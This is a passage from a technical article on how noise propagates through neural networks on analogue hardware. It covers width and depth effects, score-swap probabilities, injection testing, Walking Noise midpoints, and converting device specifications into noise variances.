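The recursion agrees with the finding that wider networks tolerate more noise. For noise in every layer, the predicted output variance is 3.5 to 17 times lower in the 350-250-200 network than in the 20-20-20 network. The larger network was also more accurate without noise (97.5% against 93.8%), so larger margins may account for part of its advantage.

Maksimov and colleagues attribute the advantage to averaging over more noisy neurons. Whether averaging helps depends on how the weights change with width, because the uncorrelated gain is $N\eta$, the number of inputs times their mean square weight. If the weights stay the same size, the gain grows in proportion to $N$, and a wider layer passes on more noise. If they shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, as the usual random starting weights do, the gain doesn't depend on the width. The gain falls with width only if the weights shrink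 faster than that. With weights of $1/N$, for instance, it is $1/N$.

The trained networks lie between the last two cases. The 350-250-200 network has ten times as many readout inputs as the 20-20-20 network, and the mean square of its readout weights is 35 times smaller (0.034 compared with 1.19). It would be 10 times smaller if the weights were proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, and 100 times smaller if they were proportional to $1/N$. The gain therefore falls only from 23.8 to 6.8, whereas full averaging would reduce it tenfold.

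Weights can shrink as $1/N$ without weakening the signal only if the neurons carry much the same information. Their contributions then add up while their independent errors partly cancel. If each added neuron carries different information, the network needs larger weights to use it. Width also doesn't reduce correlated noise, since $N$ equal weights of $1/N$ still have a correlated gain of 1.

In a convolutional layer, $N$ corresponds to the number of feature maps, so adding feature maps helps the next layer only if that layer's filter weights shrink fast enough.

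### Noise relative to the signal

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) found that noise shrank rapidly relative to the activations as it moved up the network, whichever layer it entered. This seems to contradict the Saratov experiments. They used VGG-19, a 19-layer network made up mostly of convolutions, trained on CIFAR-10 to 92.45% accuracy. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer, with the length of the noise vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) set to 10% of the length of the activation vector. At each later layer, they measured the relative noise by dividing the length of the error by the length of the noise-free activation vector.

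The 10% is noise relative to the signal, whereas a gain describes absolute noise, and one can rise while the other falls. For example, a layer might have two inputs, each with noise of variance 0.01, and two neurons, one with weights 2 and 2 and the other with weights 1 and −1. The uncorrelated gains are 8 and 2, so the total noise variance rises from 0.02 to 0.10.

The layer can lower or raise the relative noise, depending on the input. If both activations are 1, the noise-free sums are 4 and 0, and the squared length of the signal rises from 2 to 16. The relative noise falls from 10% to 7.9%, although the absolute noise grows. If the activations are 1 and −1, the sums are 0 and 2, the squared length rises only to 4, and the relative noise grows to 15.8%.

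Arora and colleagues capture this in a quantity they call noise sensitivity. For a layer or group of layers $M$ with input $x$, it is

$$\psi(M,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert M(x+\eta\lVert x\rVert)-M(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert M(x)\rVert^2}\right],$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector, $\eta$ holds one independent standard Gaussian number per input, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the noise. For a single weight matrix they prove that

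$$\psi = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2\,\lVert x\rVert^2}{\lVert Mx\rVert^2},$$

where $\lVert M\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all the squared weights, which is also the sum of the neurons' uncorrelated gains. The sensitivity is low when the matrix amplifies $x$ much more than it amplifies a random vector of the same length.

The noise in this definition is much stronger than in a real device, because its squared length is about $N$ times that of the signal in a layer with $N$ inputs. Dividing $\psi$ by $N$ gives the factor by which the layer multiplies the squared relative noise, so relative noise shrinks when this factor is below 1. Morwani and colleagues measure this factor in each layer. In the example above, it is 0.625 for the first input and 2.5 for the second.

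Training on real patterns appears to make a network less sensitive to noise. Arora and colleagues report that the weight matrices of the trained VGG-19 were far less sensitive to noise than those of a randomly initialised network, especially from the eighth layer up. They also trained AlexNet, a smaller convolutional network, once with correct labels and once with randomly shuffled ones. Both versions learned their training images perfectly, but the one trained on shuffled labels was more sensitive to noise and reached only 9.86% accuracy on new images, against 77.22% for the other. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) uses the same measures to describe how far each layer's output deviates from the digital result when convolutional networks run on analogue crossbars.

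In the VGG-19 experiment, Arora and colleagues added noise at one point, but a noisy device adds it at every layer. Suppose each layer adds relative noise of 10% and passes on half of the squared relative noise it receives. The total then levels off at 14%. If each layer passed on all of the squared noise, the total after 19 layers would be 44%. Losing half at each layer therefore limits the accumulation, but the output is always noisier than the last layer alone would make it.

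Second, their noise was scaled to the signal at each layer, while a device adds noise of a fixed size. A layer with weak activations can therefore be the most vulnerable to device noise, even if relative noise added there fades quickly in later layers.

### Tests on deeper convolutional networks

Most of the evidence on depth comes from fully connected networks, including those in which Semenova and colleagues found the limit and those of Maksimov and colleagues. Kolesnikov and Semenova's example network has only one convolution, and the noise entered after it. The studies that cover several convolutions use other kinds of noise or networks trained to withstand noise.

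In *Noisy Machines*, Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues (2020) compared three versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. The baseline has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 neurons. The wider version has 128 and 256 filters and 2,048 neurons, and the deeper version has two more convolutional layers in front. As the noise rose, accuracy fell fastest in the deeper version and slowest in the wider one. They also estimated how much information about the input remained in the output, and found that it disappeared faster in deeper and narrower networks. They argue that extra layers expose the signal to more noisy operations and that extra width gives it redundant paths.

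Both results agree with the calculations above, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the added layers have only 16 filters each, so the deeper network is also narrower at the front, and the experiment can't separate the effects of depth and width. Second, the noise was in the weights. Every position of a feature map uses the same disturbed filter, so the errors at different positions are correlated and don't average out the way independent activation noise does.

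Zhou and colleagues also tested much deeper networks with noise in the weights. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, had a test accuracy of 74.9% without noise, and 73.0%, 64.4% and 46.3% with noise of 2%, 4% and 6% of each layer's weight range. A 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 fell only from 93.8% to about 90.5% with 10% noise. ResNet-50 lost much more accuracy, but it had to distinguish 1,000 classes instead of ten, so its greater depth may not be the cause.

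*Walking Noise* (Borras, Klein and Fröning, 2022) trained LeNet-5, which has two convolutional and three fully connected layers, and a fully connected network with three layers on several sets of images. Noise was added to the activations after every layer, in both training and testing, to find the level at which each network lost half of its advantage over guessing. On CIFAR-10 this level was a standard deviation of 1.62 for LeNet-5 and 2.89 for the shallower network, which also tolerated more noise on the other three image sets. With batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer to a standard size, the levels on CIFAR-10 were closer, at 1.95 for LeNet-5 and 2.11 for the shallower network, and on MNIST LeNet-5 tolerated slightly more noise. The disadvantage of the deeper network therefore depended partly on the scale of its activations.

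When Borras and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time in LeNet-5 with batch normalisation, the first and last layers were less robust than the middle ones. Semenova and colleagues had found in 2019 that networks of linear neurons were also sensitive to noise mainly in the first and final layers. Wide middle layers can average out their own independent noise, but noise from the first layer is already shared by many neurons when it reaches them, and noise in the last layer has no later layer to reduce it. Without batch normalisation, the last two layers of LeNet-5 were exceptionally robust. Borras and colleagues attribute this partly to the layers' small size, since fewer activations receive less noise in total. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), a later account of the same work, notes that noise in the activations also represents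 errors in the weights and in the multiplication.

Wong, Guillard and colleagues (2020) ran the only one of these tests on a real analogue device, in *AnalogNet*. They ran convolutions on SCAMP-5, a camera chip with a small analogue processor at every pixel, and computed the fully connected layers digitally. With one convolutional layer of three filters, the chip classified 96.9% of the MNIST test images correctly. They then added more convolutional layers, each with three 3×3 filters and ReLU. Each added layer raised the accuracy in a noiseless simulation but lowered it on the chip.

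Wong and colleagues blame accumulated noise, and a simpler measurement on the same chip partly supports this. They loaded the value 100 into a block of 10×10 pixels, then halved and doubled it four times, which should have left it unchanged. The average fell by 30%, and the standard deviation across the pixels rose from about 2 to 6.3. The spread grew from 2% of the signal to 9%, although one badly wrong pixel contributed. The fall in the average is a systematic error, which the variance calculation doesn't cover, and it would also accumulate with every added layer. The experiment shows that adding depth can reduce accuracy overall on a real chip, but it can't separate the random and systematic parts of that loss.

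None of these studies adds independent noise to every layer of a deep convolutional network trained without noise and compares the variance of the scores with the gradient formula. Wright and colleagues came closest, but in their test the noise entered only at the input and the deeper networks had random weights. The only evidence for the formula's accuracy in deep convolutional networks is therefore the mathematics and these partial tests, so an engineer should check it by simulation on the network in question.

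## Finding out how many answers the noise changes

Noise changes a classifier's answer only if it lifts another score above the top one. How often that happens depends on the gap between the two scores and on the variance of the noise in that gap.

### The probability that two scores swap places

Take an image whose highest score without noise is $s_a$, and let $s_b$ be the score of another class. With noise, the gap between them has mean $m = s_a - s_b$ and variance

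$$V = \mathrm{Var}(s_a) + \mathrm{Var}(s_b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_a, s_b).$$

If the noise is Gaussian, class $b$ overtakes class $a$ with probability $\Phi(-m/\sqrt V)$, where $\Phi$ is again the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. (If ReLU or max pooling shifts the scores, $m$ is the gap between the shifted means.)

| Gap $m$, in standard deviations of its noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
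|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the scores swap places | 50% | 31% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0.003% |

For noise that is symmetric but not Gaussian, Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper limit of $V/(2m^2)$. At three standard deviations this limit is 5.6%, compared with 0.13% for Gaussian noise.

When the noise in the two scores is independent, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each, $V = 2\sigma^2$. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025), a study of rounding errors on graphics processors, uses this case. In the earlier example of three noisy layers, independent noise gives the gap a standard deviation of 0.14, so a runner-up that trails by 0.05 overtakes the top score in about 36% of runs.

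Independence is rarely a good assumption for noise from earlier layers, because all the scores depend on the same noisy activations. The gradient formula accounts for this if the engineer starts the backward pass from the gap instead of from a single score:

$$V \approx \sum_l \sigma_l^2 \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial (s_a - s_b)}{\partial y_{l,i}}\right)^2 .$$

An activation that raises both scores equally then contributes nothing. *Analytical Guarantees on Numerical Precision of Deep Neural Networks* (Sakr, Kim and Shanbhag, 2017) also uses backpropagation to bound the accuracy of networks that compute with rounded numbers, which avoids long simulations.

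A digit classifier has nine rivals to the top score. The probability that at least one of them overtakes it is no smaller than the largest of the nine swap probabilities and no larger than their sum. When only one rival is close, these limits nearly coincide. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) treats the opposite case, in which all the rivals are equally far behind and the noise in every score is independent. For $C$ classes, the probability that the top score stays on top is

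$$\int \phi(u)\,\Phi\!\left(u + \tfrac{m}{\sigma}\right)^{C-1} du ,$$

where $u$ is the noise in the top score in units of $\sigma$. With ten classes and a lead of $3\sigma$, any one rival overtakes in 1.7% of runs. The sum over nine rivals is 15%, and the exact probability of a changed answer is 9.8%.

### Changed answers and lost accuracy

Averaging these probabilities over the test images gives the expected share of changed answers. Accuracy falls by less, because noise also corrects some wrong answers. To separate the two effects, *Lock-in EP* (2026), a paper on hardware built from oscillators, measures the margin as the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The answer is right exactly when this margin is positive.

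Suppose the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5. At a margin of zero, the density of images is 1% per unit of margin, and it rises by half a percentage point per unit towards positive margins. The noise then turns 0.23% of the images from right to wrong and 0.17% from wrong to right, so 0.40% of the answers change but accuracy falls by 0.06 percentage points. For weak noise, the share of changed answers grows with the standard deviation of the noise, while the loss of accuracy grows with its variance.

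An engineer who needs the device to agree with the digital network should therefore measure how many answers change as well as accuracy. Shanbhag (2020), in *Deep Learning in Finite Precision*, calls the probability that the two disagree the mismatch probability.

Margins also make different networks comparable. Doubling all the readout weights quadruples the noise variance of every score but doubles the margins, so no answer changes. *Caliber* (2026), which studies noise that a service adds to the scores it returns, divides the noise variance by the square of the network's median margin. When this ratio is 1 and the noise is independent across scores, the runner-up overtakes the top score in 24% of runs on an image with the median margin. The ratio is less useful for weak noise, because most errors then come from the images with the smallest margins, which the median doesn't describe.

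### Noise that moves all the scores together

The readout weights of the example network show how misleading the variance of single scores can be. Correlated additive noise shifts each score in proportion to the sum of its weights. The two networks without pooling differ mainly in the part of this shift that is the same for all ten scores, which can't change an answer.

The gains published by Kolesnikov and Semenova are enough to remove the noise shared by all ten scores. The square root of each correlated gain, with the sign of the mean weight, is the sum of the weights into that score. Subtracting the average of the ten sums from each sum removes the shared part.

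| | 92.32% network | 92.11% network |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square of the ten sums | 498 | 272 |
| Average of the ten sums | 423 | −77 |
| Spread of the sums around their average | 263 | 260 |
| Average output variance at an intensity of 0.001 | 497 | 147 |
| Average output variance without the shared part | 139 | 136 |

The average output variance of the first network is 3.4 times that of the second, but 99% of the difference can't change an answer.

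For single pairs of digits, the variances can be even more misleading. In the 92.32% network, the scores for 0 and 8 each have a standard deviation of about 22, but they rise and fall together, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of only 0.8. In the 92.11% network, the standard deviations are 2.2 and 7.1, but the two scores' sums have opposite signs, so the gap has a standard deviation of 9.4. If the margins are similar, the network with less noisy scores is therefore far more likely to confuse a 0 with an 8.

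Kolesnikov and Semenova did not publish the margins, so we can't calculate how many answers the noise changes, but we can calculate how large a margin would be safe. In each network, the noise in the gap between two digits' outputs has a root mean square of about 17.5 across all pairs of digits. The winning digit's output therefore needs to be about 35 higher than a typical other output to stay above it in 98% of runs.

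Under very strong correlated noise, the sums alone determine the answer. A large positive error favours 6, whose score has the largest sum in both networks. A large negative error favours the answer whose score has the smallest sum, which is the answer 3 in the first network and 9 in the second. Each network would then give only two answers, whatever the image, and get about 10% of the test images right.

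The same separation is possible for uncorrelated noise, but it requires the individual weights rather than the published averages, because the covariance of two scores depends on the products of their matching weights.

### Accuracy curves without pooling

Semenova measured accuracy directly as the noise intensity rose from low values to 1. The first four networks connect the pixels straight to the ten outputs, and the noise enters at the outputs, after all the weights.

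Correlated additive noise had no effect on accuracy at any intensity, as expected, because it adds the same number to all ten scores. Uncorrelated additive noise lowered accuracy linearly, from about 92.5% to about 88% at an intensity of 1. At that intensity, the noise in the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of 2. It would lift the second-highest score above the highest in 16% of runs if the lead is 2, and in 0.13% if the lead is 6, so a loss of only 4.5 points means most images have leads of several units. The linear fall agrees with the earlier result that the loss of accuracy is proportional to the noise variance, which is twice the intensity.

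Uncorrelated multiplicative noise reduced accuracy the most, to about 30% at an intensity of 1. Correlated multiplicative noise reduced it less, because it reverses the order of the scores only in about 24% of runs, when its random factor is negative. That should leave an accuracy of about 70%.

Uncorrelated multiplicative noise is so harmful partly because it grows with the whole score, including any part that all the scores share. Scores of 2 and 0 have the same margin as scores of 12 and 10, but at a noise intensity of 0.001, the noise variance of the margin is 0.002 × 4 = 0.008 for the first pair and 0.002 × (144 + 100) = 0.49 for the second. Adding the same offset to every score makes no difference in software, but it can reduce accuracy on a device with this type of noise.

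Semenova then added a convolutional layer to the network and injected the noise there. Both kinds of additive noise did far more damage than at the output. Correlated additive noise, which had been harmless, eventually left the network unable to recognise digits.

The readout weights explain the difference. In the network with five 3×3 filters, the average uncorrelated gain of the readout layer is about 4,200, so an intensity of 0.00024 in the convolutional layer gives each score as much noise as an intensity of 1 at the output. In the network with one 5×5 filter, the gain is about 420 and the equivalent intensity is 0.0024. The gains alone don't determine which network loses the most accuracy, because the loss also depends on the margins and on how much noise the scores share. It is therefore not surprising that Semenova found no clear relationship between the loss and the number or size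 of the filters.

Uncorrelated multiplicative noise was the exception, doing less damage in the convolutional layer than at the output. Semenova attributes this to smaller readout weights, whose mean square is supposedly ten times lower in the convolutional networks. The published values don't support this. The mean square is 0.73 to 1.29 in the networks with a convolution. Without one, it is about 1.77 in three networks and 0.62 in the fourth.

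A better explanation is that noise at the output multiplies each score by a single random factor, while noise in the convolutional layer multiplies each of the hundreds or thousands of terms that add up to the score by its own random factor. If a score of 10 is the sum of 100 terms of 0.1, noise of intensity 0.001 gives the score a variance of 0.2 when applied at the output and 0.002 when applied in the convolutional layer.

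Semenova and Brunner (2024), in *Impact of white noise in artificial neural networks trained for classification*, found a similar pattern in a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 20 sigmoid neurons. None of the four types of noise had a noticeable effect below an intensity of about 0.02, about 20 times the strongest noise in the optical device that inspired the study. Above that, additive noise did much more harm in the hidden layer than at the output.

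Semenova and Brunner's earlier studies, which measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the output, had suggested the opposite, because noise in the last layer reaches the output in full. They explain the new result partly by saying that noise shifts all the outputs by the same amount, but only correlated noise does this. Uncorrelated noise at the output is nearly harmless because, as they also point out, the top score of a well-trained network is usually far ahead of the rest.

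### Running an injection test

A network needs to be tested with noise even if it is accurate without it. *AnalogNAS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of network designs for analogue hardware, includes some networks that are over 90% accurate on standard hardware but under 20% accurate with noise. An injection test finds such networks before anyone builds or buys a device, and it also checks the variance calculation.

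1. Run the test images without noise. Save the scores, the predicted class and the typical size of the activations in each layer.
2. List the places where the device adds noise, such as the weighted sums or the outputs of the activation function. For each place, set the type and strength of the noise from measurements of the device.
3. Add noise at one of these places, keep the weights fixed, and run each image at least 100 times with fresh noise. Record the mean and variance of every score, the variance of the gap between the top two scores, and how often the class changes.
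4. Compare these results with the calculation.
5. Do the same for every other place, and then add all the noise at once.
6. Repeat the full test at several times the measured noise strength to see how much room the device has before accuracy falls.

How the test and the calculation disagree helps locate the mistake. If the calculated variance is wrong even for weak noise, the engineer has probably used a wrong gain or left out a covariance. If it is wrong only for strong noise, the tangent rule has probably failed. A change in the mean scores suggests that the error comes from a nonlinear step such as ReLU or max pooling.

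If the predicted means and variances of the scores match the measured ones but the predicted number of changed answers doesn't, the errors in the scores are probably correlated or not Gaussian. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* applies the same check to rounding errors, comparing the measured rate of changed answers with the rate predicted for independent Gaussian noise.

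### Walking Noise and the midpoint noise level

The last step of the test produces a curve of accuracy against noise strength. In their method *Walking Noise*, Borras and colleagues reduce this curve to one number, the midpoint noise level. They inject Gaussian noise either after every layer at the same strength or after one layer at a time. Moving the noise from layer to layer yields a midpoint for each layer and gives the method its name.

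To find the midpoint, they fit an S-shaped curve to the measured accuracies:

$$F(\sigma) = a_{\min} + \frac{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}{1 + e^{(\sigma - \mu)/s}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the injected noise, $a_{\max}$ is the highest accuracy, $a_{\min}$ is usually the accuracy of random guessing, and $s$ sets how gradually the curve falls. At the midpoint $\mu$, accuracy is halfway between $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$, which is 42.5% for a network with 75% accuracy on ten classes. The fit uses all the measured points and their uncertainties, so it gives a steadier estimate of $\mu$ than picking the single point nearest the halfway mark.

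The method gives very different results depending on whether the network was trained with noise. The midpoints given earlier for LeNet-5 come from networks trained with noise. Borras and colleagues also trained the same designs without noise and injected it only during testing. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, made the same comparison for LeNet-5 and two deeper convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

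| Network on CIFAR-10 | Study | Midpoint, trained without noise | Midpoint, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 without batch normalisation | Borras and colleagues | 0.25 | 1.62 |
| LeNet-5 with batch normalisation | Borras and colleagues | 0.20 | 1.95 |
| Fully connected without batch normalisation | Borras and colleagues | 1.63 | 2.89 |
| Fully connected with batch normalisation | Borras and colleagues | 0.33 | 2.11 |
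| LeNet-5 | Wang and colleagues | 0.29 | 2.59 |
| VGG-11 | Wang and colleagues | 0.15 | 2.96 |
| ResNet-18 | Wang and colleagues | 0.49 | 3.02 |

An engineer whose network was trained on a digital computer needs the column for training without noise. The figures for training with noise are 1.8 to 19 times higher and rank the networks differently. Batch normalisation raises the midpoint of LeNet-5 after training with noise but lowers it after training without noise. VGG-11 is more robust than LeNet-5 after training with noise but less robust after training without it.

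Each point on the curves for training with noise belongs to a different network, trained at that noise level, so the midpoints of those curves also don't describe any single network. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* reports that the accuracy of such a network drops quickly when the noise in use differs from the noise in training.

The midpoint $\mu$ is a standard deviation, so to compare it with the Saratov results we convert it to an intensity, $\mu^2/2$. The midpoint of 0.25 becomes an intensity of 0.031, and 1.62 becomes 1.3.

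The midpoint is useful for comparing networks, but it is too high for a practical limit because the network has already lost half its advantage over guessing. A practical limit also depends on $s$. On the fitted curve, the network has lost 5% of its advantage at a noise level of $\mu - 2.94\,s$. With a midpoint of 0.25, this is 0.16 if $s$ is 0.03 but only 0.07 if $s$ is 0.06. The formula also fails for curves with more than one drop. Without batch normalisation, the accuracy of LeNet-5 trained with multiplicative noise in one layer fell to a plateau and then fell again, so Borras and colleagues had to fit two S-shaped curves.

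### Mistakes that distort the test

With too few repeats, the results scatter. Accuracy can appear to rise with more noise, or two curves can cross in one test and not in the next. The number of repeats needed depends on the quantity being measured. A variance estimated from 10 runs of one image is typically off by 47%, compared with 14% for 100 runs. If noise changes an image's class in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will include no change.

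Accuracy over a whole test set needs fewer repeats, because the random changes average out across images. Ten runs of 10,000 images, as in Maksimov and colleagues' tests, give 100,000 answers and a standard error of at most 0.16 points if every image gets its own noise. The scatter is largest when accuracy is near 50%, so the steep part of the curve needs the most runs. Wang and colleagues also repeated each test ten times, but with ten separately trained networks, which measures how much networks differ. An engineer with one trained network should repeat the noise on the same weights.

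Another mistake is to add noise of the same size to every layer without checking how large the activations are. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the digital network's answers unchanged. But if noise of a fixed size enters between the two layers, this rescaling reduces the variance it causes at the output by a factor of 100. A test with fixed noise therefore makes layers with small activations look fragile, and its result depends on how the weights are scaled. The noise should instead match the range of values that the device uses for each layer. Borras et al. and Wang et al. use the same noise strength in every layer, so their midpoints partly reflect the size of the activations.

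Testing only one layer at a time makes a network look more robust than it is. Suppose the gap between two scores is 3, and noise in each of three layers adds a variance of 1 to that gap. With noise in all three layers, the variances add up to 3 and the scores swap order in 4.2% of runs. Noise in a single layer swaps them in only 0.13% of runs, so adding the three single-layer rates gives 0.4%.

The difference can be far larger in networks trained with noise. Borras and colleagues found that some layers could have multiplicative noise with a standard deviation of $10^{10}$ while the network lost no more than ten points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, provided the rest of the network was noise-free. These layers had learned to encode information only in whether activations were zero or non-zero, which the noise-free layers after them could still use. When all the layers were noisy, the midpoint for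 LeNet-5 was 0.63.

Finally, variance and accuracy can each be misleading without the other. Output variance includes harmless noise that shifts all the scores by the same amount. Accuracy can stay almost constant while the noise grows towards the size of the margins, as it did up to an intensity of 0.01 in the one-layer network of Maksimov and colleagues. Also recording the margins shows how much more noise the network can tolerate before accuracy starts to fall.

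## Applying the calculation to analogue hardware

The calculation and the injection test both require a noise variance for each layer, in the same units as that layer's values. Device descriptions usually give a signal-to-noise ratio, an effective number of bits or an average error instead. An engineer can convert each to a variance, but papers define them differently, and using the wrong definition can change the calculated variance by a factor of 12 or more.

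### From a specification to a variance

Semenova and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as the mean of a signal divided by its standard deviation. A ratio of 20 on an activation of 0.8 therefore means a standard deviation of 0.04, a variance of 0.0016 and a noise intensity of 0.0008. Electronics datasheets often give the signal-to-noise ratio as a power ratio in decibels instead. 30 dB is a power ratio of 1,000, or an amplitude ratio of about 32, so the noise's standard deviation is 3.2% of the typical signal.

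Both ratios give the size of the noise, not the error rate, although Semenova and colleagues write that a system with a ratio of 10 would misclassify 10% of the time. The error rate also depends on the gap between the top scores. If the top two scores are 10 and 5 and each has independent noise of 10%, the gap has a standard deviation of 1.1, and the scores swap places in fewer than one run in 100,000. If they are 10 and 9, they swap in 23% of runs.

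A device has $b$ effective bits if its total error has the same variance as the rounding error of an ideal $b$-bit converter. The ideal converter divides its range $R$ into $2^b$ steps of width $\Delta = R/2^b$, and its rounding error has variance $\Delta^2/12$. Some papers on photonic chips, which compute with light, instead define $b = \log_2(R/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For the same number of bits, this definition gives 12 times the variance.

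*Versatile silicon integrated photonic processor* (2025) reports a resolution of 7.32 bits and a noise variance of 0.0125. Since $\log_2(2/0.0125) = 7.32$, 0.0125 is almost certainly a standard deviation, for outputs that cover a range of 2, such as −1 to 1. If the chip runs a layer whose weighted sums lie between −8 and 8, one unit on the chip represents 8 units in the network, so in the network's units the noise's standard deviation is 8 times larger and its variance 64 times larger.

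| How the engineer reads the figures | Standard deviation in the layer | Variance | Noise intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 is a standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 7.32 bits follows the converter definition | 0.029 | 0.00083 | 0.0004 |
| 0.0125 is a variance | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.4 |

The first row is the correct one to use. Its variance of 0.010 is for noise in the weighted sum, so the noise enters before the activation function. An active ReLU neuron passes this noise on unchanged, and the earlier trained 3×3 filter, with its gain of 4.98, would raise its variance to about 0.05.

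The engineer should also check how much of the range the layer uses. If the sums only reach ±2 but the scale allows ±8, the noise stays the same while the signal is a quarter of the size it could be.

Measuring the device directly is more reliable, because the measurement includes every source of noise. The engineer feeds in one input many times and computes the variance of each output. Semenova and colleagues used 300 repeats in their simulations, which gives a variance to within about 8%. Their noise formula also shows how to separate the types. An activation $x$ with both additive and multiplicative noise has variance

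$$2D_A + 2D_M\,x^2 ,$$

so the engineer repeats the measurement for several values of $x$ and plots the variance against $x^2$. The intercept is $2D_A$ and the slope is $2D_M$. A variance of 0.0002 at $x=0$ and 0.0022 at $x=1$, for instance, gives intensities of 0.0001 and 0.001. The covariance of two neurons over the same runs gives the correlated part, because independent noise contributes nothing to it.

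In *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025), five copies of a chip each ran the same test ten times. Random noise made each chip's accuracy vary between runs, with a standard deviation below 0.14%. The chips also differed from one another because of manufacturing variation, which repeated tests on a single chip cannot reveal.

### Which physical sources count as additive noise

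| Source | Variance it adds to a weighted sum | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal noise in the readout amplifier | Constant | Additive, uncorrelated |
| Rounding in a converter | Constant within the converter's range | Additive, uncorrelated |
| Photon shot noise | Proportional to the light on the detector | Between additive and multiplicative |
| Read noise in memory cells | Proportional to the sum of the squared inputs | Additive if that sum is similar for all images |
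| Read noise in a shared reference column | Proportional to the sum of the squared inputs | Additive, correlated across one array |
| Fluctuating laser power | Proportional to the squared signal | Multiplicative, correlated |

Light has shot noise because photons arrive individually and at random. If a detector receives $N$ photons on average, the count has a standard deviation of $\sqrt N$, so the relative error is about 3% for 1,000 photons and 0.1% for a million. According to *Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation*, demonstrations of very low optical energy used hundreds to thousands of photons per weighted sum, while millions are more typical. Many chips represent a signed number as the difference between two light levels. If each of the two detectors receives 1,000 photons on average, the difference averages zero but still has a standard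 deviation of about 45 photons, so the noise behaves more like additive noise than the single-detector formula suggests.

Memory cells produce read noise because their conductance fluctuates. If each weight has an independent random error of variance $\sigma_w^2$, the weighted sum has an error of variance $\sigma_w^2 \sum_j x_j^2$. With $\sigma_w = 0.01$ and 512 inputs whose mean square is 0.25, this variance is 0.0001 × 128 = 0.0128. In a convolution, slow changes in conductance cause correlated errors across the positions of a feature map, like the weight noise discussed earlier.

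The reference column in some analogue arrays is a source of correlated additive noise. A cell's conductance can't be negative, so these arrays store each weight plus a fixed offset and subtract the current of a reference column from every output (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026, *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*). Noise in that column therefore enters all the outputs together.

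The optical device that inspired the Saratov and Besançon models had fairly little noise. In their comparison, Semenova and Brunner put its strongest noise at an intensity of about 0.001. Semenova and colleagues use intensities of 0.001 for multiplicative noise and 0.0001 for additive noise in their simulations.

### Why digitising between layers doesn't remove the noise

Most working systems convert the weighted sums to digital numbers after every layer. This conversion does not clean the signal the way it does in a digital circuit, because a trained network's activations can fall anywhere in the range.

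Suppose an activation should be 0.500, noise has moved it to 0.537, and the converter's steps are 0.01 wide. The converter outputs 0.54, and the next layer receives the noise along with the signal. With very wide steps the noise would often disappear, but an activation near the edge of a step would sometimes jump a whole step. If activations are spread evenly over the steps, the rounding error is independent of the noise, and the average squared error is exactly

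$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{12}.$$

Conversion adds error on average, whatever the step size. If the noise has variance 0.002 and the converter's range is 2, an 8-bit converter raises the total variance by 0.25%, to 0.002005, while a 4-bit converter raises it to 0.0033.

A large layer also needs several conversions for each output. If it has 8,192 inputs and the array has 512 rows, the engineer must split it into 16 tiles, convert each tile's partial sum and add the results digitally. The sum of the 16 independent rounding errors has 16 times the variance of one error.

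Demirkiran, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *A blueprint for precise and fault-tolerant analog neural networks*, calculate that summing 128 products of 8-bit inputs and 8-bit weights produces 22 bits of information, so an 8-bit converter loses 14 of them. Keeping all 22 would take far more energy, because each extra bit roughly quadruples the converter's energy use. However, Xiao, Feinberg and colleagues (2021), in *On the accuracy of analog neural network inference accelerators*, found that a network can be highly accurate without a separate converter level for every possible output. The rounding variance is a better guide than the number of lost bits, because it can be compared directly with the noise already present.

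Conversion can remove noise if the network has learned to use only a few levels. In AnalogNet, Wong and colleagues replaced each value in the final feature maps with 1 if it exceeded a learned threshold and 0 otherwise. Noise then has no effect on a value far from the threshold but can flip a value near it. The network reached 96.9% accuracy on MNIST after they retrained the fully connected layers on outputs recorded from the camera chip, so that figure includes adaptation to the chip's errors.

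### Errors that are not random noise

Writing a weight into a memory cell causes a systematic error of the kind described earlier. *Accuracy and Resiliency of Analog Compute-in-Memory Inference Engines* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) puts the standard deviation of this error at 4% to 7% of the full range for one type of transistor memory. For weights between −1 and 1, that is 0.08 to 0.14. The formula for read noise still applies, but it now gives the variance between chips. On any one chip the error is fixed, so averaging repeated runs doesn't reduce it. An engineer who has the chip can estimate the weights it actually holds from its inputs and outputs, then run the network in software with those weights.

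Random noise can also turn into a fixed error. Many chips read a cell while writing it and stop when the reading matches the target, so a noisy reading leaves the wrong weight in the cell. In simulations reported in *HARP* (2026), a 20-layer network whose weights were written by a conventional method kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10 when read noise was below 0.2 of a conductance step, but lost more than 20% at 0.8 of a step.

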